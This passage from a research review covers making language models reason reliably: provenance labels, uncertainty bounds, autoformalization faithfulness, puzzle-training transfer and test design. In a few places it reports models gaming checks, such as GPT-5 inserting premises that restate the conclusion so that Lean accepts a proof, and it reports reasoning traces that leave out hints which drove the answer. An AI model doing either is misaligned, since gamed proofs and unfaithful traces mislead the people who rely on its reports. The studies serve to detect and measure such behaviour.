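*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes the second experiment, which fine-tuned a model on documents about many invented facts, with each fact placed in a special tag before its document. The aim was to have the model treat anything inside the tag as if it had learned it in pre-training. On some tests, this worked nearly as well as training on each fact separately, but on others it fell short. The model's belief in tagged statements kept rising as the number of training facts grew. The tag had come to mean something like "accept this", even for false statements, so a label that marks text as factual is reliable only if the process that applies it is reliable.

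Bengio and colleagues could object that both experiments used models trained to predict words. Their Predictor would start from random parameters and learn to estimate truth, so it would have no prior tendency to absorb claims from its training text. But they also suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data as a first test.

### Source labels in JT-Safe-V2

*JT-Safe-V2* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler form of labeling already used to train a 35-billion-parameter model from the Chinese group JIUTIAN Research. The developers began each document with labels such as its source, subject, date and credibility. They did not score the model on predicting these labels, so it could use them to predict the text but did not learn to write them.

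The labels apply to documents, whereas LawZero's would apply to single claims. The model is also still trained to predict the next word. If a forum post labeled unreliable contains the sentence "The Earth is flat," the model learns to expect that sentence after such a label. It doesn't learn to give the claim a low probability of being true.

The developers continued training an existing model with and without the labels. The version with labels did better throughout on three broad tests of knowledge, one in English and two in Chinese. They also compared fine-tuning with and without labels on four models. The table gives the change in score, in points, when they added the labels:

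| Model | TruthfulQA | Chinese-SimpleQA | C-Eval | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JT-Safe-V2-35B | +4.94 | +2.53 | +0.34 | +0.35 |
| Qwen3-30B | +1.39 | +0.20 | +1.39 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B | +1.26 | +0.74 | +0.50 | +0.03 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.26 | +0.60 | −1.54 | −2.19 |

The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, the test where knowing which claims are unreliable would help most. The labels helped the Qwen models less and made the largest of them worse on three of the four tests. The developers suggest that labels help only when they match the rest of a model's training. This fits the tag experiment, in which the model learned the label's meaning from many examples.

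These results can't show how much the source and date contributed, because the labels also described each document's reasoning, purpose and intended readers, and the comparison added or removed the whole label.

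## What the training guarantees and how to test it

Once a program has checked a model's derivation from stated premises, developers need to judge how far to trust the conclusion and whether the model will reason as well on the next problem. They need different evidence for each, because one checked derivation doesn't show how the model will do on other problems, and a high test score doesn't show that a particular conclusion is true.

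### How doubt passes from premises to conclusion

When a solver or a proof checker such as Lean accepts every step of a derivation, the premises entail the conclusion, at least in their formal versions. This is true even if the model found the derivation by luck. The conclusion can still be false if a premise is false.

The philosopher Ernest Adams studied how much doubt a conclusion can inherit. He used "uncertainty" for the probability that a statement is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives his basic result for valid arguments, which Patrick Suppes first proved in 1966:

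uncertainty of the conclusion ≤ sum of the uncertainties of the premises

In a valid argument, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of each premise's probability of being false.

Suppose a model reasons from these four premises:

1. Contracts from before 2020 that nobody has amended need 30 days' notice.
2. This contract is from before 2020.
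3. Nobody has amended this contract.
4. The company gave notice 20 days ago.

Suppose a model deduces from four premises that a notice period has ten days left. If each premise is 95% likely to be true, the chance that at least one is false is at most 4 × 5% = 20%, so the conclusion is at least 80% likely. This holds even if the errors are related, for example because one careless clerk supplied all four premises. If the errors were independent, all four premises would be true with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81.5%.

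The bound depends on the number of premises, not the number of steps. A valid 100-step proof from these four premises would have the same 80% guarantee. With 20 premises at 95% each, the uncertainties add up to 100%, so the guaranteed probability falls to zero. To guarantee that a conclusion from 20 premises is at least 95% likely, each premise would have to be 99.75% likely.

No better general bound exists for arguments whose premises are consistent and all necessary. In the worst case, no two premises are false at once, and the conclusion is false whenever any premise is. An irrelevant premise adds no uncertainty to the conclusion, however doubtful the premise is, and redundant evidence reduces the uncertainty. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975), imagine a telephone survey in which 629 of 1,000 people say they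 are Democrats. Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats depends on all 1,000 answers, whose chances of error sum to more than 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats is false only if at least 30 of the 629 answers are wrong. On average 6.29 of them will be, so the chance of 30 or more is at most 6.29/30, or about 21%.

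The premise probabilities still have to be estimated. If the estimates come from a fact-checker that sometimes accepts false claims, its errors carry over into the sum.

### Adding the chance of a mistranslation

The solver checks formulas, but the user cares about sentences. If any formula fails to match its sentence, the proof may be about something else, so the bound needs another term:

uncertainty of the conclusion ≤ sum of the uncertainties of the premises + chance that some formula is unfaithful

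The contract argument has five sentences to translate, including the conclusion. If each has a 2% chance of being mistranslated, the extra term is at most 10%, and the guarantee falls from 80% to 70%.

Real error rates vary widely. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that translates mathematics papers into Lean. Four experts reviewed its translations of 494 items from 20 papers and judged 473 (95.7%) faithful. At that error rate of 4.3%, five sentences could add 21 points of uncertainty, which would leave a guarantee of about 59%.

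Legal language is harder to translate into logic. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translate rules from two Texas codes into logic, back into English and into logic again. A solver then compared the two formulas. Before any repair, they were equivalent for only 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the code. Some of these failures come from the translation back into English, so the first formula may have been right. Equivalence also doesn't prove that the first formula is faithful to the rule. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version will lack it too, and the second formula will match the first.

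An average mistranslation rate also does not show which proofs are mistranslated. Experts who reviewed 137 proofs for *LeanSide* (2026), a system for checking students' proofs, found at least one erroneous step in 57 of them, or 42%. If such a system revised its translation until Lean accepted it, it might silently correct a student's mistake. Mistranslation could then be most common in proofs that contain mistakes, which are the ones the system is meant to catch.

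A model that writes both the translation and the proof could make its task easier by changing the premises. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 logic problems. When the models translated and proved in one pass, they showed no sign of systematic cheating and usually reported failure if they couldn't find a proof. When GPT-5 had to write a proof from a fixed translation, it added a premise of its own in 107 of 909 attempts. Of the 105 additions analyzed, 59 stated the conclusion. Lean accepts such a proof because every statement follows from itself, but a program can catch the addition by comparing the premises before and after the proof is written.

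DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed a fixed translation, and its errors were in the translation. In one problem, a premise stated the place where someone had won, and the question was whether he had won at a particular event. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as though it named the event, after writing in its trace that this reading would make the theorem trivial. Comparing the two stages can't detect this kind of error, because the premises are the same in both.

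Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, check translations from English into logic without relying on another language model. Their program parses each English sentence with a hand-written grammar, derives the logical readings the grammar allows, and certifies the model's formula if a solver finds it equivalent to one of them. They passed translations by three small models to an exact reasoner. On ProofWriter's problems, the reasoner got 85.2% of its answers right with unchecked translations and 100% when every sentence had a certified translation. But the share of questions it answered fell from about 90% to 25.5%, because a single uncertified sentence prevents it from answering the whole problem.

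Even a certified formula may not express what the writer meant. "Every student read a book" can mean that they all read the same book or that each read some book, and the program accepts either reading. It has also accepted "no A is P" as a reading of sentences like "Some A is not P", which hardly any speaker would intend. Language models are still a poor substitute for the program. When Clark and Katz made single changes to long formulas, the best of the three models they used as judges accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the altered ones.

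Some translations fail because the sentences leave out what everyone takes for granted. *Know Your Limits* (2026) reports that models working on legal texts often answered "entailment" where a solver answered "neutral", because the argument needed an assumption the text never stated. The models may well have been right about the law, but the unstated assumption is another premise, so its uncertainty should be added to that of the stated premises.

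### What "sound" means when a model supplies the truth values

In some systems, the language model decides which simple statements are true. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of a 2025 paper, describes one such system and proves that its reasoning is sound. A system of rules is sound if it derives only what the premises entail, so unlike an argument, it can be sound even if every premise is false. It is complete if it can derive everything the premises entail.

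For each simple statement, the system asks the model whether it can verify the statement and, separately, whether it can refute it. The statement counts as true if the model can only verify it and false if the model can only refute it. If the model can do both, its knowledge is contradictory, and if it can do neither, its knowledge is incomplete. The system stores each result so that it can't change during a proof, and it uses a logic in which a contradiction doesn't entail every statement.

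Allen and colleagues prove soundness by showing that any set of stored values is one of the assignments the logic already allows. The logic's rules hold under every such assignment, so they hold under the model's assignment. The same proof would work if coin tosses supplied the values. Allen and colleagues point out that their theorems concern how the reasoner treats the values, not whether the values are right.

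When judging claims from two collections of factual questions, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, which newer models have since replaced, gave a definite verdict on 58% to 59% of the claims. On those, they averaged a macro-F1 of 0.70 for one collection and 0.74 for the other. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for true claims and one for false ones. Each score combines the share of such claims that the judge finds with how often it is right when it labels a claim that way, and 1 is perfect. A user who wants true conclusions from this system still needs Adams's bound, and with judges of this quality the premises remain very uncertain.

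### Does practice on puzzles carry over?

No theorem guarantees that a trained model will reason correctly in its next argument, so the evidence has to come from tests on problems unlike those in training. Several groups have used mathematics problems for such tests.

In *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen2.5 models on generated problems from up to 35 kinds of logic task, rewarding only correct answers in the required format. The table compares the trained models with their base models and with Alibaba's instruction-tuned versions. The figures are percentages, and BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

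| Model | BBEH | MATH 500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 3.8 | 64.6 | 0.3 |
| 7B, instruction-tuned | 12.4 | 76.4 | 6.3 |
| 7B, trained on logic | 8.0 | 71.8 | 10.0 |
| 32B, base | 3.3 | 68.6 | 4.5 |
| 32B, instruction-tuned | 17.5 | 82.2 | 10.0 |
| 32B, trained on logic | 25.5 | 82.0 | 19.6 |

The gains over the base models look large, but almost any training in answering questions in a set form would help a base model, which has had little practice at it. Both logic-trained models did better than their instruction-tuned versions on AIME 2024, but the smaller one did worse on the other two tests.

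In *LogicPuzzleRL* (Wong, Deng and colleagues, 2025), training on seven kinds of puzzle raised a model's average on seven mathematics tests from 44.5% to 48.2%, though scores fell on three of the tests. The gains on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and AMC 2023, which has 40, amount to two and three problems respectively. Training only on zebra puzzles, the kind in ZebraLogic, slightly lowered the average.

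In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) took OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, which had already learned some mathematics, and trained it further on only four kinds of grid puzzle. The model was first trained to imitate correct solutions written by a DeepSeek model, and then trained by reinforcement learning. One version of the reinforcement learning gave a bonus for correct solutions to which the fine-tuned model assigned low probability. They tested the model after each stage on the 100 olympiad mathematics problems in OlymMATH's hardest tier. The table also includes results on AIME 2025, an easier competition.

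| Training so far | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on puzzles | 1.5 | 16.0 | 9.4 |
| Imitating puzzle solutions | 2.7 | 23.0 | 27.0 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 2.8 | 29.0 | 29.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with the bonus instead | 3.2 | 36.0 | 28.5 |

Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single attempt, and pass@32 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 32 attempts. The rise in pass@32 from 16% to 36% therefore means that the model now solves some problems that it previously failed in all 32 attempts. But a user who asks once gets the right answer about 3% of the time, and one who asks 32 times still has to work out which answer is right.

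Small changes in accuracy can also produce large changes in pass@32. A model with a 1% chance of solving each problem on each attempt would score 1 − 0.99³², or about 28%.

The 20-point rise is too large to be chance, but its cause is less clear. Seven points came from imitating DeepSeek's solutions, so the model may have picked up a general style of reasoning from a stronger model. On AIME 2025, imitation accounts for nearly all of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. The seven points from the bonus are uncertain. The reinforcement-learning version with the bonus solved 16 problems that the version without it missed, and missed 9 that the other solved, a split that chance could easily produce. Maniparambil and colleagues also chose the bonus version's checkpoint for its mathematics results, which tends to inflate its scores.

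As a side effect, ordinary reinforcement learning made the model propose tentative claims 70% less often on the mathematics problems and abandon a line of thought 80% less often. On puzzles, the model could usually identify the right approach at once, so trying out assumptions added little to its reward. The bonus partly restored these behaviors.

Mathematics tests can't show whether a model reasons from the premises it is given, because the premises in those tests are rarely false, missing or in dispute. PROOF-R1's success with seven new rules of inference is more relevant, though that test was small and the prompt explained the rules.

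### Learning the statistics instead of the rules

A model can also do well on new problems of a familiar kind without having learned to reason. Honghua Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022). They trained BERT, an early language model, on simple problems made of facts and if-then rules, after showing that some setting of its parameters would solve every such problem. BERT became nearly perfect on new problems from the same generator. It did much worse on problems that a different program drew from the same space, with the same vocabulary and kind of rules.

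The model had learned statistical clues. For example, a given statement is more likely to be provable when the problem contains more rules, so counting rules helps in guessing the answer. A developer can balance the data to remove one such clue, but Zhang and colleagues argued that removing all of them is infeasible because they are inherent in logical problems.

BERT is out of date, but newer models and datasets show the same weakness. In one set of ProofWriter problems, the word "not" was enough to predict most answers, and models trained on ScaleLogic problems did no better than guessing on much longer proofs. A high score on new problems from the training generator therefore doesn't show whether a model learned the rules or only clues that usually predict the answer.

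### When the written trace is not the source of the answer

Even a valid trace may have played no part in producing the answer, because a model can reach an answer for some other reason and then write an argument for it. The argument supports the conclusion just as well as if it had produced the answer. But the trace is then a poor guide to what the model will do on the next problem, where that other reason may be absent.

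To test whether a model's reasoning trace includes what influenced its answer, researchers ask a question with and without a hint that favors one answer, such as a remark that a professor would choose B. If the model switches to B only when the hint is there, the hint changed the answer, and the trace should mention it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

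Other studies have found higher rates, depending on the model and the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews several of them. One found that reasoning models acknowledged hints much more often than ordinary models, though it used only hints that appealed to the user's opinion. Another gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Some of those omissions are not misleading, because a model can solve a puzzle without using the hint. But if the hint did supply the answer, the model would give a right answer with a plausible argument, and neither an outcome reward nor a step checker would penalize it.

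Another approach is to interfere with the trace. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four such tests from earlier work:

- **Early answering.** The model answers without reasoning. If the answer is the same as before, the trace may have been unnecessary.
- **Added mistakes.** The researchers insert an error, such as "2021" for "2018", and let the model continue. If the answer depends on the trace, it should change.
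- **Paraphrase.** They reword the trace without changing its meaning. The answer should stay the same.
- **Filler.** They replace the trace with meaningless text. If the answer survives, its content wasn't needed.

None of these tests is decisive alone. A model that keeps its answer after a mistake is added to its reasoning trace may have ignored the trace, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it.

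Sometimes a model's written reasoning visibly contradicts its final answer. In one problem that Kim and colleagues studied, DeepSeek-R1 misread "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. It concluded in its trace that the answer was uncertain, but then answered "true". The correct answer was "false".

### A test plan

A useful test starts with 200 problems that the trained model usually gets right, with answers that a solver has confirmed. The developer then changes one thing at a time. The contract problem illustrates the six changes:

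| Test | Change to the problem | Right result | What a failure exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh symbols | "Contract" and "notice" become invented words. | Same answer | Reliance on familiar words or stored knowledge |
| Longer proofs | The notice period follows from a chain two or three times as long as any in training. | Accuracy holds up | A procedure that works only at familiar lengths |
| Unseen rules | The proof needs a rule of inference kept out of training. | A valid derivation | Memorized patterns in place of entailment |
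| Removed premises | The signing date disappears. | Abstention that names the missing date | Guessing, or completing a familiar pattern |
| Swapped beliefs | The same argument leads to something absurd, such as 30 years' notice for a parking ticket. | Same verdict on validity | The content effect |
| Changed sources | The date comes as a supposition, the manager's word or a signed copy. | Same derivation, different status | Losing track of what someone has checked |

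The test on longer proofs should add only steps that every proof must include, since a shortcut may otherwise make a long problem easy. For unseen rules, the developer should run one version that explains the rule in the prompt and one that doesn't. The removed-premise test should also include the intact problems, to check whether the model abstains when it has enough information to answer. In the changed-source test, a solver can grade the derivation but not whether the answer presents its conclusion as assumed or verified, so someone has to check that the answer keeps a phrase such as "if the manager is right".

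Clark and Katz list small edits that produce near misses: reversing an implication, adding or removing a negation, deleting a condition, swapping "all" and "some", exchanging the two parties to a relation, or substituting another name or predicate. They used a solver to confirm that every edit changed the formula's meaning. A reasoning test must also check whether the conclusion still follows, because a premise can change in meaning and still entail the same conclusion.

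Two hundred problems give only a rough measurement. If a model's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its score on n independent problems is √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. For n = 200:

| True accuracy | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 points | ±6.9 points |
| 80% | 2.8 points | ±5.5 points |
| 95% | 1.5 points | ±3.0 points |

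Maniparambil and colleagues used 200 test problems for each kind of puzzle. On one kind, two versions of their model scored 53.5% and 56.6%. The margin of error on that 3.1-point difference is nearly 10 points if we treat the two scores as independent, so the result doesn't show which version is better.

Rewording the same 200 problems gives a more precise comparison than writing new ones. Suppose accuracy falls from 87% to 80% when the words become unfamiliar. With two separate sets of problems, that seven-point drop has a margin of error of ±7.2 points, so it could be chance. With paired problems, only those whose result changed contribute to the drop. If 20 went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, the margin is ±4.9 points, and the drop is probably real.

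Dividing the problems into groups widens the margin of error for each group. The swapped-belief test needs both valid and invalid arguments, each with believable and unbelievable conclusions. With only 200 problems, each of these four groups has 50, and the margin at 80% accuracy is ±11 percentage points. Detecting a small content effect would take many more problems.

A model that makes no mistakes on 200 problems could still have a true error rate of up to about 1.5%. If the six tests are independent, a developer who runs them all on a model that no change affects has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level.

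These margins assume that the problems are independent, but generated problems often share templates. If 200 problems come from 20 templates and, for each template, the model gets either every version right or every version wrong, the test is only as informative as 20 independent problems. At 80% accuracy, the margin is then about ±18 points instead of ±5.5.
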